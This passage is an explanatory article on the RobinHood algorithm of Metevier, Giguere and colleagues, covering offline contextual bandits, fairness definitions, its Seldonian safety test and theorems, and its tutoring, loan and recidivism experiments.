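# Stephen Giguere and RobinHood: offline contextual bandits with high-probability fairness guarantees

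## Fair decisions from past records: the problem before RobinHood

RobinHood is a machine-learning algorithm that uses records of past decisions about people, such as loan approvals, to learn a new rule for making them. The user chooses a definition of fairness and a failure limit, say 5%, and the algorithm keeps the probability of returning a rule that breaks the definition at or below that limit. Blossom Metevier, Stephen Giguere and five colleagues presented it in *Offline Contextual Bandits with High Probability Fairness Guarantees* at NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences, in December 2019. Giguere, the second author, was then a doctoral student at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, working under two of his co-authors, Philip Thomas and Yuriy Brun. The other three were Emma Brunskill of Stanford University, Sarah Brockman and Ari Kobren.

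### Learning from a lender's records

Suppose a bank has ten years of loan files. Each file records what the bank knew about an applicant, such as income, debts and employment (the context), whether it approved or refused the loan (the action), and the financial result (the reward). A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each context, and the policy that produced the files is called the behavior policy. In offline learning, the bank uses only these files to look for a policy with a higher expected reward, before it changes how it treats anybody.

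Each file shows the result of only the action the bank took, so the bank learned whether an applicant repaid only if it approved the loan. Problems with this structure are called contextual bandits, after slot machines ("one-armed bandits"), because a gambler at a row of them sees the payout of only the arm just pulled. Ordinary classification is easier because every training example comes with the right answer, so one can score any new rule against it. One can't score a new lending policy this way when it approves someone the old policy refused, because the file doesn't show whether that person would have repaid.

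The usual way around this is importance sampling. It takes the cases in which the behavior policy happened to choose the action that the new policy favors, and counts them more heavily. Multiply each recorded reward by the new policy's probability of the recorded action, divide by the behavior policy's probability of it, and average over all n records:

estimated reward = (1/n) Σ rᵢ × π_new(aᵢ | xᵢ) / π_old(aᵢ | xᵢ)

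Suppose 100 past applicants had the same recorded features, and the behavior policy, which approved such people with probability 0.2, approved 20 of them. Fifteen repaid and earned the bank 1 unit each, five defaulted and cost it 1 unit each, and a refusal earns 0. The old policy therefore averaged (15 − 5)/100 = 0.10 per applicant. To estimate the average for a new policy that approves with probability 0.6, we weight each recorded approval by 0.6/0.2 = 3 and each refusal by 0.4/0.8 = 0.5, which gives (15 × 3 − 5 × 3 + 80 × 0.5 × 0)/100 = 0.30. The estimate is three times the old average because the new policy lends to the same kind of applicant three times as often.

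The estimate is right on average, but it may be far from the true value on any one set of records. If the behavior policy had approved with probability 0.02, the files would hold about two approvals, each with a weight of 30. The estimate would then be 0.60 if both borrowers repaid and 0 if one defaulted.

Importance sampling fails when the bank had zero probability of approving certain applicants. Its files then contain only refusals for them, all with reward 0, so the formula gives 0 even if they would have repaid reliably. The method therefore requires the behavior policy to have given some positive probability to every action the new policy would take, in every context where it would take it. This requirement is called a support condition. A bank that has always refused everyone below a fixed credit score cannot use this method to learn about lending to them. A NeurIPS 2019 reviewer of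 *Offline Contextual Bandits with High Probability Fairness Guarantees* noted that the submission never mentioned the condition, though work on offline bandits usually states it. The condition is particularly important for fairness because a bank has the fewest records of loans to the groups it has shut out.

### What counts as fair

The policy that earns the most can still treat two groups of applicants very differently. Preventing this requires defining which differences count as unfair, and there are many possible definitions. In UMass Amherst's announcement *New Machine Learning Algorithms Offer Safety and Fairness Guarantees*, Thomas mentioned a recent paper that listed 21. Three are enough to follow the work on RobinHood.

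Statistical parity, also called demographic parity, requires the bank to approve both groups at the same rate. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011) state more generally in *Fairness Through Awareness* that the people who receive any given decision should have the same demographics as the population they come from.

Disparate impact compares the two approval rates as a ratio. In *Certifying and removing disparate impact*, Feldman, Friedler and colleagues (2014) say a selection process has disparate impact if the minority's rate is 80% of the majority's or less, a threshold they took from a rule of thumb of the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission. The term comes from the law. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*, the US Supreme Court ruled against an employer whose test and diploma requirements tracked race without mentioning it. Computer scientists have used the term rather loosely. *The four-fifths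 rule is not disparate impact* (2022) argues that a ratio below 0.8 does not establish a legal case. Such a case needs an appropriate statistical test, a well-chosen comparison population and a causal link, and the defendant can then still offer a justification.

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, define equal opportunity as giving loans to the same share of the people who would repay in each group. They object to parity because a bank can meet it by choosing carefully in one group and carelessly in the other, and because, where the groups repay at different rates, it rules out approving exactly the people who will repay. Equal opportunity is hard to measure from loan files, though, since nobody observed which refused applicants would have repaid. RobinHood relies on the user to supply an unbiased estimate of the error rates involved.

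A lender can satisfy one of these definitions and violate another. Suppose 80 of 100 applicants in group A would repay, and 50 of 100 in group B. A bank with perfect foresight approves those 130 people and satisfies equal opportunity. Its approval rates are 80% and 50%, so parity fails, and the ratio of 0.625 is well under 0.8. The bank could restore parity by approving 65 people from each group, but it would then deny 15 people in A who would have repaid while approving every repayer in B, which violates equal opportunity. If it approved 80 from each group, including everyone who would repay, it would satisfy both definitions but knowingly make 30 loans in B that will go bad.

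In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) studied scores that estimate the probability of an outcome, such as a defendant reoffending. They considered three fairness conditions. The first is calibration within each group, which means that among people in either group with a score of 0.7, 70% should turn out positive. The second is that people who turn out positive should have the same average score in both groups, and the third is that people who turn out negative should too. They proved that all three conditions can hold together only if prediction is perfect or the groups have equal base rates, meaning the same share of positives.

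The reason takes a few lines, and Matsui Smola and Smola (2026), in *The Pokémon Theorem*, give it in a more general form. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate p. Let y be the average score of the positives and x that of the negatives, the same in both groups by assumption. Then p = p·y + (1 − p)·x in each group. Subtract one group's equation from the other's:

p_A − p_B = (p_A − p_B)(y − x)

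If the base rates differ, y − x must equal 1. Scores run from 0 to 1, so every positive has a score of 1 and every negative a score of 0. Relaxing the three demands helps little, because Kleinberg and colleagues showed that even approximate versions require nearly perfect prediction or nearly equal base rates.

Fairness criteria conflicted in the dispute over COMPAS, a risk score that US courts use. The news organization ProPublica objected that the score's error rates differed between Black and white defendants, and its developer answered that the score was calibrated. Both claims were accurate. Matsui Smola and Smola prove that no finite list of such criteria can certify fairness, because as long as the two groups' data differ, some criterion not on the list fails.

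Another NeurIPS referee pressed this point, writing that the fairness of a decision rule depends on how people built it and where they use it, and that an algorithm that accepts many definitions of fairness does not reconcile them. That seems right. In RobinHood's guarantee, a policy is "fair" if it meets the definition its user wrote down.

### Fair bandits that learn by trying

Before RobinHood, most work on fairness in bandits dealt with learners that gather their own data. In *Fairness in Learning*, Joseph, Kearns and colleagues (2016) imagined a lender who learns online. In each round, one applicant from each of k groups applies, and the lender picks one, sees how the loan turns out and adjusts. Their fairness rule concerns individuals. With probability at least 1 − δ, the lender must never give an applicant with a lower expected reward a higher chance of being picked than one with a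 higher expected reward. The rule does not require statistical parity, and a group with lower average creditworthiness may end up with fewer loans.

The best policy already obeys the rule, but the rule can slow the lender's learning. Until the evidence separates two applicants, the lender has to give them equal chances, even if one already looks like the better choice. Joseph and colleagues proved that in the simplest version, with k groups and no contexts, a fair learner can need on the order of k³ rounds before its average shortfall from the best policy starts to shrink, while an unconstrained learner needs on the order of k. For ten groups, that is a thousand rounds instead of ten, ignoring constants. For some contextual problems, the number of rounds needed grows exponentially with the number of features.

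A lender might accept this. In a hospital it would mean assigning treatments at random until it was clear which worked better, and in a criminal court it would mean doing the same with sentences, which no one would accept. Hospitals and courts do have records of past decisions, and learning a policy from them exposes no one to an untested choice until the policy is used, so any check on it has to come before then. Earlier bandit work also addressed different kinds of fairness. *Group-Sensitive Offline Contextual Bandits* (2025) describes that work as concerned mainly with how often each action is chosen or with fairness to individuals, and lists RobinHood among the few attempts to address disparities between demographic groups.

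### The Seldonian framework

The common way to discourage a learning algorithm from doing something is to add a penalty. The bank would maximize profit minus λ times the gap in approval rates, where λ is a weight it picks by hand. Suppose one policy earns 100 with a gap of 15 percentage points, and another earns 90 with a gap of 3. At λ = 0.5 the first scores higher, 92.5 to 88.5. At λ = 1 the second does, 87 to 85. The switch comes at about 0.83, a figure that depends on the profits and gaps of policies the bank has yet to evaluate, so a bank that wants the gap under 5 points cannot work out the right λ from that limit alone. Even with a well-chosen λ, the gaps are estimated from a sample, and a policy with a small gap in the sample may have a large one among next year's applicants.

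Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues, in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, a report in *Science* of 22 November 2019, moved the burden from the user of an algorithm to its designer. The user supplies a function g that measures the undesirable behavior and is at most 0 for an acceptable solution. For the bank, g(θ) could be the absolute gap in approval rates under the policy with parameters θ, minus a tolerance ε of 0.05. The user also supplies the failure limit δ. The designer then has to produce an algorithm a that satisfies

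Pr(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ

Here D is the data set, and a(D) is what the algorithm returns when trained on D. Thomas and colleagues call such an algorithm Seldonian, after Hari Seldon, a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation* novels. Thomas explained in UMass Amherst's announcement that Asimov's robots freeze because their laws require certainty that no human will come to harm, and Seldon's solution is to reason about safety in probabilities.

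The data set D is the only random quantity in the formula. Any particular policy either satisfies g(θ) ≤ 0 or does not, and the probability describes how often the algorithm returns an unfair policy across the data sets it might have received. If a thousand banks each drew their own files from the same population and ran the algorithm with δ = 0.05, we should expect at most 50 of them to end up with an unfair policy. This does not mean that a given policy treats 95% of applicants fairly. The guarantee applies to the algorithm, much as a 95% confidence level applies to the method of computing an interval.

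No algorithm could provide such a guarantee if it always had to return a policy, because a data set of forty loan files, for example, is too small to establish much. A Seldonian algorithm may therefore return "No Solution Found", which counts as an acceptable output. The algorithms in the *Science* report do this whenever their chosen solution fails a test on held-out data. Some of these algorithms use a convenient approximation, such as treating sample means as normally distributed, and Thomas and colleagues call those quasi-Seldonian.

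In their diabetes experiment, they compared a constraint with a penalty. Two algorithms adjusted a patient's insulin doses in a metabolic simulator, using records from earlier days. The conventional algorithm used importance sampling and a reward that penalized low blood sugar, but it often proposed dosing policies that made low blood sugar more common. The Seldonian algorithm never did so in 200 trials, and it found safe improvements with one to five months of data. They acknowledge that results from a simulator may not hold for real patients, but a penalty that fails to prevent the harm it targets would be a problem in lending too.

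Giguere and Brun concentrated on the classification experiments, which used the entrance exams of 43,303 students in Brazil to predict whether a student's grade point average would exceed 3.0. The experiments applied five definitions of fairness between men and women. With δ at 0.05, the Seldonian classifiers stayed within the limit for all five. Two established fairness-aware methods, Fairlearn and Fairness Constraints, each produced unfair classifiers under at least one definition. Thomas and colleagues state that the framework does not protect against bad behavior that the user never thought to specify.

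The idea was older than the *Science* report. Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2017) set out the formula and the diabetes example in an August 2017 preprint, *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved*, although the project's website, Seldonian ML's *Seldonian Machine Learning Toolkit*, dates the idea's introduction to 2019. Giguere and Brun are not among the preprint's four authors.

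By 2019, the classification algorithm let a user type in g as an expression built from error rates and ordinary arithmetic. The algorithm that learned from logged decisions accepted only constraints that kept some measure of harm from rising above its level under the old policy. A user could not, for example, require it to approve men and women at rates within five percentage points of each other. Metevier, Giguere and their co-authors made it possible to use typed expressions when learning from logged decisions.

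## How RobinHood works and what its theorems guarantee

RobinHood takes a set of records, one or more constraint objectives g, and a failure limit δ for each objective. It splits the records in two. Candidate selection uses one part to pick a single policy that has high estimated reward and looks likely to be fair, which it judges by predicting the result of the safety test. The safety test uses the other part to compute an upper bound on each g for that policy. If every bound is at most 0, RobinHood returns the policy. Otherwise, it returns No Solution Found (NSF).

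### Writing a fairness definition as a formula

Giguere's doctoral dissertation, *Safe and Practical Machine Learning* (2021), explains that the first Seldonian algorithms needed an unbiased estimate of g itself, meaning one that is right on average. This rules out estimating a gap in approval rates by taking the absolute difference between the rates in a sample. If a policy approves men and women at exactly the same rate, their sample rates will still usually differ slightly, and the absolute value makes that difference positive whichever rate is higher. The estimated gap is therefore above 0 on average, although the true gap is 0.

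UMass' *Advanced Topics*, a tutorial from the research group behind RobinHood, credits Giguere with the solution. The user builds g from simpler quantities, called base variables, that are easy to estimate. For example, the approval rate for men is a base variable. Its estimate is the average probability with which the new policy would approve the men in the records, which doesn't require knowing who repaid. A base variable that depends on results, such as the average reward from female applicants, requires importance sampling.

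The user then types g as an expression, combining base variables by addition, multiplication, negation, division, absolute value and maximum. Subtraction and minimum follow from these. Here are five common definitions, where PR is a group's approval rate, FPR (false positive rate) is the share of its non-repayers whom the policy approves, and FNR (false negative rate) is the share of its repayers whom the policy refuses:

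| Definition | g(θ) |
|---|---|
| Statistical parity | \|PR_men − PR_women\| − ε |
| Disparate impact | 0.8 − min(PR_men/PR_women, PR_women/PR_men) |
| Equal opportunity | \|FNR_men − FNR_women\| − ε |
| Predictive equality | \|FPR_men − FPR_women\| − ε |
| Equalized odds | \|FNR_men − FNR_women\| + \|FPR_men − FPR_women\| − ε |

These are the standard forms, which Seldonian ML's *Tutorial E* also uses. The supplement to the RobinHood paper, *Constructing Constraint Objectives for Common Fairness Definitions*, mistakenly divides false positives by the number of repayers instead of non-repayers. Its formula for equalized odds also wrongly subtracts one group's true positive rate from the other's false positive rate.

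The interface also accepts quantities that have no unbiased estimate, as long as the user can bound them. Metevier and colleagues imagine a program that assigns tutorials on consumer economics to people in Maryland and Mississippi and measures their savings over the next year. Mean income in 2015 was $75,847 in Maryland and $40,593 in Mississippi, so no tutorial could make the results equal. A more reasonable requirement is that people in each state do nearly as well as they would under the best possible policy. That policy is unknown, but one can compute an upper bound on the reward of every policy and take the highest. However many policies there are, the result is too low with probability at most δ, because it is at least as high as the best policy's own bound, which is too low with probability at most δ.

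### The safety test

The safety test starts by putting a confidence interval around each base variable. Suppose the held-out data provide m independent estimates of a base variable, each between a and b. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, says that their average is unlikely to be far from the true value. The interval is the average plus or minus

margin = (b − a) √(ln(1/δ′) / 2m)

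where δ′ is the share of the failure limit assigned to this base variable. RobinHood divides δ equally. With two base variables and δ = 0.05, each gets 0.025. If each interval is wrong at most 2.5% of the time, then at least one of them is wrong at most 5% of the time.

RobinHood then combines the intervals according to the expression, always allowing for the worst case. The upper bound of a difference is the upper bound of the first interval minus the lower bound of the second. For a product, RobinHood multiplies the endpoints in all four combinations and keeps the lowest and highest results. For an absolute value, it reflects the negative part of the interval onto the positive side. Dividing by an interval that contains 0 gives no usable bound.

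Suppose the fairness constraint is statistical parity with ε = 0.2 and δ = 0.05, and the candidate policy approves 62% of men and 58% of women on the held-out data. Approval probabilities are between 0 and 1, so b − a = 1.

| | 200 people per group | 400 people per group |
|---|---|---|
| Margin on each rate | 0.096 | 0.068 |
| Men's approval rate | 0.524 to 0.716 | 0.552 to 0.688 |
| Women's approval rate | 0.484 to 0.676 | 0.512 to 0.648 |
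| Men's rate minus women's | −0.152 to 0.232 | −0.096 to 0.176 |
| Absolute gap | 0 to 0.232 | 0 to 0.176 |
| g (gap minus 0.2) | −0.2 to 0.032 | −0.2 to −0.024 |
| Result | NSF | RobinHood returns the policy |

The observed gap is 4 points in both columns, and the limit is 20. With 200 people per group, the true gap could plausibly be as large as 23 points, so the policy fails. It would pass with 289 or more per group. Halving the margin between the observed gap and the limit quadruples the number of people needed, so a bank that wanted the gap under 5 points would need about 74,000 held-out people per group to approve the same policy.

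The formula's margin covers only one side of the estimate. A two-sided interval needs ln(2/δ′), which the supplement leaves out. The omission doesn't matter for a gap between two groups. If men's true rate is higher, the bound on the gap can fail only if men's rate is above its interval or women's rate is below its own, and each has a probability of at most 2.5%. Some other expressions can fail in either direction and would need the wider margin.

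Hoeffding's inequality needs much more data when g involves rewards, because importance sampling multiplies some rewards by large weights and the margin grows with the range of the weighted rewards. If a loan earns or loses 1 unit and the weight on an approval is 30, a weighted reward can range from −30 to 30. With 400 people, the margin is then about 4 units, which is useless for comparing averages that must be between −1 and 1.

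RobinHood can use Student's t instead, with margin (σ/√m) × t, where σ is the standard deviation of the sample and t is the 1 − δ′ percentile of Student's distribution with m − 1 degrees of freedom. This margin depends on how much the estimates vary in the sample rather than how much they could vary. Suppose the policy in the example approves or refuses each person outright. With 200 people per group, the t margins are about 0.068 and 0.069 and the bound on the gap is 0.177, so the policy passes with the same data that were too few for Hoeffding's inequality.

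Student's t interval assumes that the sample mean is normally distributed, so RobinHood is only quasi-Seldonian when it uses this interval. The assumption is reasonable for approval rates in large samples, but it can be badly wrong for weighted rewards. If the old policy approved certain applicants with probability 0.02, there is a 13% chance that a sample of 100 of them contains no approvals. Every recorded reward is then 0, σ is 0, and the interval shrinks to a single point, even though the estimate is still uncertain.

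### Candidate selection

The safety test checks only one policy, so candidate selection has to choose it well. In their experiments, Metevier and colleagues used 40% of the training data for candidate selection and 60% for the safety test. There is no known best split. Candidate selection can pick a poor policy if it has too little data, but even a good policy can fail the safety test if too little is left for that step.

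Candidate selection scores each policy. For each g, it predicts the upper bound that the safety test would compute, using averages from the candidate data and the number of people in the safety data. If every predicted bound is at most 0, the score is the policy's estimated reward. Otherwise, the score is the lowest estimated reward of any policy, minus the amount by which the predicted bounds exceed 0.

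Suppose the lowest reward is 0. Policy A earns 0.30 with a predicted bound of 0.10, B earns 0.28 with a bound of 0.02, and C earns 0.20 with a bound of −0.01. Their scores are −0.10, −0.02 and 0.20, so C is chosen even though it earns the least. A flat penalty would also have ruled out A and B, but UMass' *Candidate Selection* explains that making the penalty depend on the size of the violation pushes the search toward policies that will pass. Here, B scores higher than A because it is closer to passing.

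RobinHood makes the predicted intervals twice as wide as the real ones because a search that compares thousands of policies on the same data tends to pick one whose gap looks small there by chance, and such a policy often fails on new data. UMass' *A Simple Seldonian Algorithm* calls the doubling "a hack" and describes this overconfidence as a problem mainly when reward and fairness conflict.

The hack can reduce reward when samples are small. In the parity example with 400 held-out people per group, the doubled margins are 0.136 each, so the predicted bound on the gap is at least 0.272 even for a policy with no gap. Every policy therefore gets a penalty, and the search picks the one with the smallest gap in the candidate data, regardless of its reward. That policy may well pass the real test, but reward can affect the choice only with about 740 or more people per group.

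Metevier and colleagues searched for the highest score with CMA-ES, a "black-box" optimizer that needs only the scores. It tries a batch of parameter settings, then centers the next batch on the ones that scored best. *Group-Sensitive Offline Contextual Bandits* says that black-box search makes RobinHood hard to apply to large data sets with many features. *Tutorial E* notes that any search method preserves the safety guarantee as long as it uses none of the safety data, and Seldonian ML used a form of gradient descent instead.

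### Theorem 1: the limit on unfair policies

Theorem 1 guarantees that, for each constraint, the probability that RobinHood returns a policy with g > 0 is at most δ. In the proof, θc is the candidate policy and U is the upper bound on g(θc) computed from the safety data.

1. Suppose RobinHood returns an unfair policy. Then it did not return NSF, which by definition has g = 0, so it returned θc, and g(θc) > 0.
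2. RobinHood returns θc only if U ≤ 0. The true g(θc) must therefore be greater than U, which means that the upper bound was too low.
3. For any policy chosen in advance, the upper bound is too low with probability at most δ. The confidence intervals and the arithmetic on them ensure this.
4. Candidate selection used none of the safety data, so as far as those data are concerned, θc is a policy chosen in advance. Step 3 applies to it, and the probability of returning an unfair policy is at most δ.

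The argument depends on the fourth step. If a search tried 100 slightly unfair policies on the safety data, each with an independent 5% chance of passing by luck, at least one would pass 99.4% of the time. Real policies tested on the same people give related results, so the figure would be lower, but it could still be far above 5%. Giguere gives this as the reason for testing a single candidate, since a valid test of several would take much more data.

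The proof doesn't require candidate selection to work well. A bad search or a misleading prediction leads to more NSFs or lower rewards, but it doesn't change the limit on the probability of returning an unfair policy.

δ bounds the probability that a run returns an unfair policy, counting runs that end in NSF, so the probability that a returned policy is unfair can be higher than δ. Suppose a thousand banks run RobinHood with δ = 0.05, 900 get NSF, and 50 of the other 100 get unfair policies. The guarantee holds because only 5% of all runs returned unfair policies, but half of the returned policies are unfair. If no fair policy exists, every policy RobinHood returns is unfair, and the theorem only ensures that it returns one with probability at most δ.

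Each constraint has its own δ, so with two constraints at 0.05, the chance of returning a policy that violates at least one may be as high as 0.10. A bank that wants 0.05 overall can set each to 0.025. The proof also requires the records to be independent draws from the population the policy will serve. A NeurIPS reviewer observed that the guarantee comes mostly from this assumption and asked what could replace it.

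### Theorem 2: finding a fair policy if there is one

An algorithm that always returned NSF would satisfy Theorem 1 perfectly. Theorem 2 shows that RobinHood is better than that. If a fair policy exists, the probability that RobinHood returns a fair policy approaches 1 as the number of records grows. UMass' *Plotting* calls an algorithm with this property consistent. The theorem has five assumptions:

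1. The policies and their scores are smooth enough. One can divide the set of policies into regions where a small change in a policy makes only a small change in its score.
2. g is a continuous function of the base variables, so small errors in them cause small errors in g. Every permitted operation meets this condition except division, which meets it when the denominator is positive.
3. At least one policy has g below 0 by some margin, which can be tiny.
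4. The estimated reward of each policy converges to its true expected reward. For importance sampling, this requires the support condition: the old policy must have tried the relevant actions.
5. The confidence intervals on the base variables shrink to the true values. Hoeffding's intervals do, and so do Student's t intervals if the standard deviation is finite.

As the data grow, all the margins, including the doubled ones, shrink toward 0, so the predicted bound for each policy approaches its true g. The score of the fair policy in assumption 3 approaches its true reward, while every unfair policy is eventually penalized. The smoothness assumption ensures that this happens for all policies together, even though there are infinitely many. Candidate selection eventually picks a policy with g below 0, and the bound in the safety test eventually drops below 0 too.

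The third assumption is easy to satisfy for most of the definitions in the table, although a reviewer called it very strong. A policy that approves everyone with the same probability has no gap in approval rates or error rates, so g = −ε, which is below 0 whenever the user allows any tolerance. If the user demands exact equality (ε = 0), g can never be below 0, and the user should expect NSF however much data there is. The assumption can also fail when a constraint concerns results instead of approvals, or when several constraints conflict. NSF is then the right answer, and Theorem 1 still holds because it doesn't use this assumption.

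Theorem 2 has two other limits that matter more in practice. It does not specify how many records are enough, a question the reviewer noted remains open. It also assumes that candidate selection finds the policy with the highest score. CMA-ES does not guarantee this, since it may settle on a policy that is only better than its neighbors. Theorem 2 therefore applies to an idealized RobinHood, while Theorem 1 covers the program that Metevier and colleagues ran, provided its confidence intervals are valid.

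### Why return no policy at all?

Another reviewer asked why RobinHood doesn't return a uniformly random policy instead of NSF, and suggested that such a policy would be fair in the tutoring experiment. For loans, a uniformly random policy would satisfy statistical parity because it approves everyone with the same probability, but it would do so regardless of how likely they are to repay.

Random choice is not always fair either. One version of the tutoring experiment includes a tutorial that gives women a wrong definition and men the right one. Assigning tutorials at random would give both groups this tutorial equally often, but only the women's results would suffer. Since the user can write almost any g, no single fallback policy is safe for every g. When RobinHood returns NSF, the user decides what to do next, and may know of a suitable default or prefer to collect more data.

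Still, counting NSF as fair is only a convention. If a bank gets NSF and keeps its old policy with a 30-point gap, its applicants are no better off, but the run counts as a success under Theorem 1. Giguere acknowledges that NSF is unacceptable in some applications and suggests that an algorithm designed for one definition of fairness may suit them better.

When RobinHood returns NSF, it also does not report why. The bank may have too few records, the search may have missed a good policy, or the constraints may be impossible to satisfy together. More data would help in the first case but not in the last. UMass lists two open problems: explaining an NSF and reusing data after one. For now, a bank that tries again needs entirely new records for the safety test, because the old ones influenced its decision to look for another policy.

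## The 2019 experiments: tutoring, loans and criminal risk scores

Metevier and colleagues tested RobinHood on choosing tutorials for learners, approving loans, and classifying criminal defendants by risk. In each experiment they trained RobinHood and several competing algorithms on data sets of increasing size, repeated this 30 or 50 times, and checked the resulting policies on records they had set aside. They plotted the average reward, the solution rate (how often an algorithm returned a policy instead of NSF), and the failure rate (how often it returned an unfair policy). The failure limit δ was 5%.

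According to the abstract on the NeurIPS site, RobinHood produced fair policies in all three applications, and its rewards were competitive with those of the other algorithms. Metevier and colleagues also describe its failure rates as acceptable in all three.

### The competing algorithms

Two of the competitors, POEM and Offset Tree, learn from logged decisions but have no fairness constraint. *Improving Offline Contextual Bandits with Distributional Robustness* (2020) explains that ranking policies by estimated reward alone is risky because importance-sampling estimates can be far off. POEM therefore adds a penalty that grows with the variance of the estimate. Offset Tree converts the records into ordinary classification examples, treating a high reward as evidence for the recorded action and a low reward as evidence for an alternative. It gives more weight to actions that the old policy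 rarely chose.

If POEM or Offset Tree returns an unfair policy, that shows the user needed a fairness constraint, but not that RobinHood enforces one better than another fairness method would. NaïveFairBandit is a more informative comparison. It scores policies much as RobinHood's candidate selection does, but it searches on all the training data, doesn't double the intervals, and never returns NSF. Comparing it with RobinHood therefore shows the combined effect of the held-out test and the doubled intervals.

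A NeurIPS reviewer asked for a simpler baseline that uses a Lagrange multiplier, a penalty weight λ that the learner raises for as long as the policy breaks the constraint. The reviewer expected this to "do pretty well" and wondered whether NaïveFairBandit already worked this way, since the submission lacked the pseudocode. NaïveFairBandit has a similar purpose, but it penalizes a confidence bound on g and uses black-box search. The published comparison has no Lagrangian baseline. Seldonian ML's *Tutorial D* later used Lagrange multipliers for candidate selection, followed by the usual safety test, so it doesn't show how well they would do without that test either.

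### Tutoring

For the tutoring experiments, Metevier and colleagues recruited 2,581 people (1,403 women and 1,178 men) on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each person read a tutorial about an invented mathematical operator, A$B = B × ⌈A/10⌉. The brackets mean rounding up, so 16$4 = 4 × 2 = 8. Each person then answered ten fill-in-the-blank questions about the operator. The tutorial was the action and the test score was the reward.

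One tutorial explained the operator with computer code and example problems. Another explained it in a convoluted way with fewer examples. A third, the biased tutorial, gave men a straightforward definition and women a wrong one.

There were two constraints, one for each gender. For women it was

g(θ) = women's average score in the records − women's expected score under θ − ε

and the constraint for men had the same form. A policy is fair under this definition if neither group's expected score falls more than ε below that group's own past average. Nothing requires men and women to score alike.

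The first experiment used two tutorials and 1,988 people, with men and women in similar proportions. The second added the biased tutorial and used all 2,581 people, but Metevier and colleagues reweighted the records to imitate a population that was 80% men. Each man's record therefore counted about 4.8 times as much as each woman's. The following invented scores show why the reweighting matters:

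| Tutorial | Men's score | Women's score | Average with 46% men, as recruited | Average with 80% men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 7 | 7 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Convoluted | 5 | 5 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Biased | 9 | 2 | 5.2 | 7.6 |

With the people recruited, a learner that maximizes the average score would choose the code tutorial. With 80% men, it would choose the biased tutorial, because the gain for men would outweigh the loss for women. The switch comes at about 71% men. This assumes the policy cannot use gender. If it could, it would give men the biased tutorial and women the code tutorial. Nobody would read a wrong definition, and the average score would be 8.6.

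The constraints rule out giving everyone the biased tutorial, unless ε is very large. Suppose the old policy gave each tutorial to a third of the people, so women averaged 4.7 and men 7. Under the biased tutorial alone, women would average 2, which is far too low to satisfy the constraints.

However, the constraints would still permit a good deal of harm. Even with ε = 0, a policy could give the biased tutorial to a random 47% of people and the code tutorial to the rest. Women would average 4.7, as before, and men would average 7.9. The overall average would be 7.3, higher than with the code tutorial alone, so RobinHood would select this policy over that one if it had enough data. Nearly half the women would get wrong instructions, but the policy would count as fair because the constraint compares their results with a past average that the wrong instructions had already lowered.

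One NeurIPS reviewer doubted these constraints for a related reason. The reviewer wrote that if the constraints only keep each group's expected result in line with its past average, they merely ensure that each group is well trained, and the paper should tone down its language of fairness. The reviewer saw the actual contribution as making a model adhere to chosen statistical properties and giving developers tools to check them, and considered that valuable. The objection to calling the tutoring constraints "fair" is strong, because they permit so much harm.

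The tutoring experiments also used bootstrap confidence intervals. The bootstrap repeatedly samples the existing records with replacement and recomputes the estimate each time to see how much it varies. These intervals are only approximately valid, so this version of RobinHood was quasi-Seldonian.

### Loans

The loan experiments used the Statlog German credit data set, which has 20 attributes for each of 1,000 people and a label marking each person as a high or low credit risk. Metevier and colleagues used 40% of the data for training and 60% for checking the policies. They took each applicant's sex from an attribute that combines it with marital status.

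The loan experiment recast a classification problem as a bandit problem. The action was to approve or refuse, and the reward depended on whether that decision suited the applicant's credit label, so the label can be worked out from the action and the reward. A refusal with a low reward, for example, means that the applicant was a good risk and that approval would have earned a high reward. A real bank's records don't contain this information for the people it refused. The experiment therefore tests whether RobinHood can enforce a constraint, but leaves out the main difficulty of learning from a lender's records.

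One experiment enforced disparate impact. The paper prints the constraint as

g(θ) = max(PR_men/PR_women, PR_women/PR_men) − ε

and gives ε as −0.8, where PR is the approval rate. No policy can satisfy this. The two ratios are reciprocals, so the larger is never below 1, and g is never below 1.8. RobinHood should have returned NSF nearly every time, but it did return policies.

The most likely explanation is that the formula is missing a minus sign in front of each ratio. With those signs, it becomes 0.8 minus the smaller ratio, which is the four-fifths rule. Giguere used this form for disparate impact in the dissertation, but with a ratio of false positive rates instead of approval rates. Seldonian ML also uses the smaller ratio, and its interface sets the threshold to 0.8 by default. These later versions make the explanation plausible, but confirming it would require the code from the 2019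 experiment.

The other loan experiment enforced statistical parity with a loose limit of ε = 0.23. A policy that approved 70% of men and 47% of women would count as fair, even though it would fail the four-fifths rule with a ratio of 0.67. Over 50 trials, RobinHood's reward approached that of Offset Tree and NaïveFairBandit as the training data grew toward 400 records. The competitors also began returning fair policies very quickly. Metevier and colleagues concluded that the policies with the highest reward were already fair.

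A NeurIPS reviewer, who saw the plots before the loan results were added, asked why the competitors' failure rates approached RobinHood's as the training data grew. This may be because POEM and Offset Tree get closer to the policy with the highest reward when they have more data. Their failures disappear if that policy is fair, but become more consistent if it is unfair, as with the invented tutoring scores. RobinHood's safety test is therefore most useful when data are scarce or when reward and fairness conflict. In the parity experiment, a bank with 400 records would have done about as well without the test, though it could not have known this in advance.

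The parity result also depended on an approximation. Of the 400 training records, 240 went to the safety test. Even if these were 120 men and 120 women, Hoeffding's inequality would give a margin of 0.124 on each approval rate. The upper bound on the gap would then be at least 0.248, above the limit of 0.23, so every policy would fail the test. Since RobinHood returned policies, it must have used narrower intervals, presumably from Student's t, and was again only quasi-Seldonian.

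Seldonian ML later used the same credit data for ordinary classification, with a stricter ratio of 0.9. In 50 trials at each of 15 sample sizes, its quasi-Seldonian algorithm never broke the constraint, while an unconstrained classifier and the fairness-aware method Fairlearn often did. But the quasi-Seldonian algorithm returned NSF in some trials even with all 1,000 records, so a lender with a small data set may have to wait for more data before it gets any policy.

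### Criminal risk scores

The recidivism experiment used data that ProPublica collected on defendants in Broward County, Florida. The policy had to predict the data set's "decile score" label. The constraint allowed a gap of at most 10 percentage points (ε = 0.1) between racial groups in how often the policy chose a given classification.

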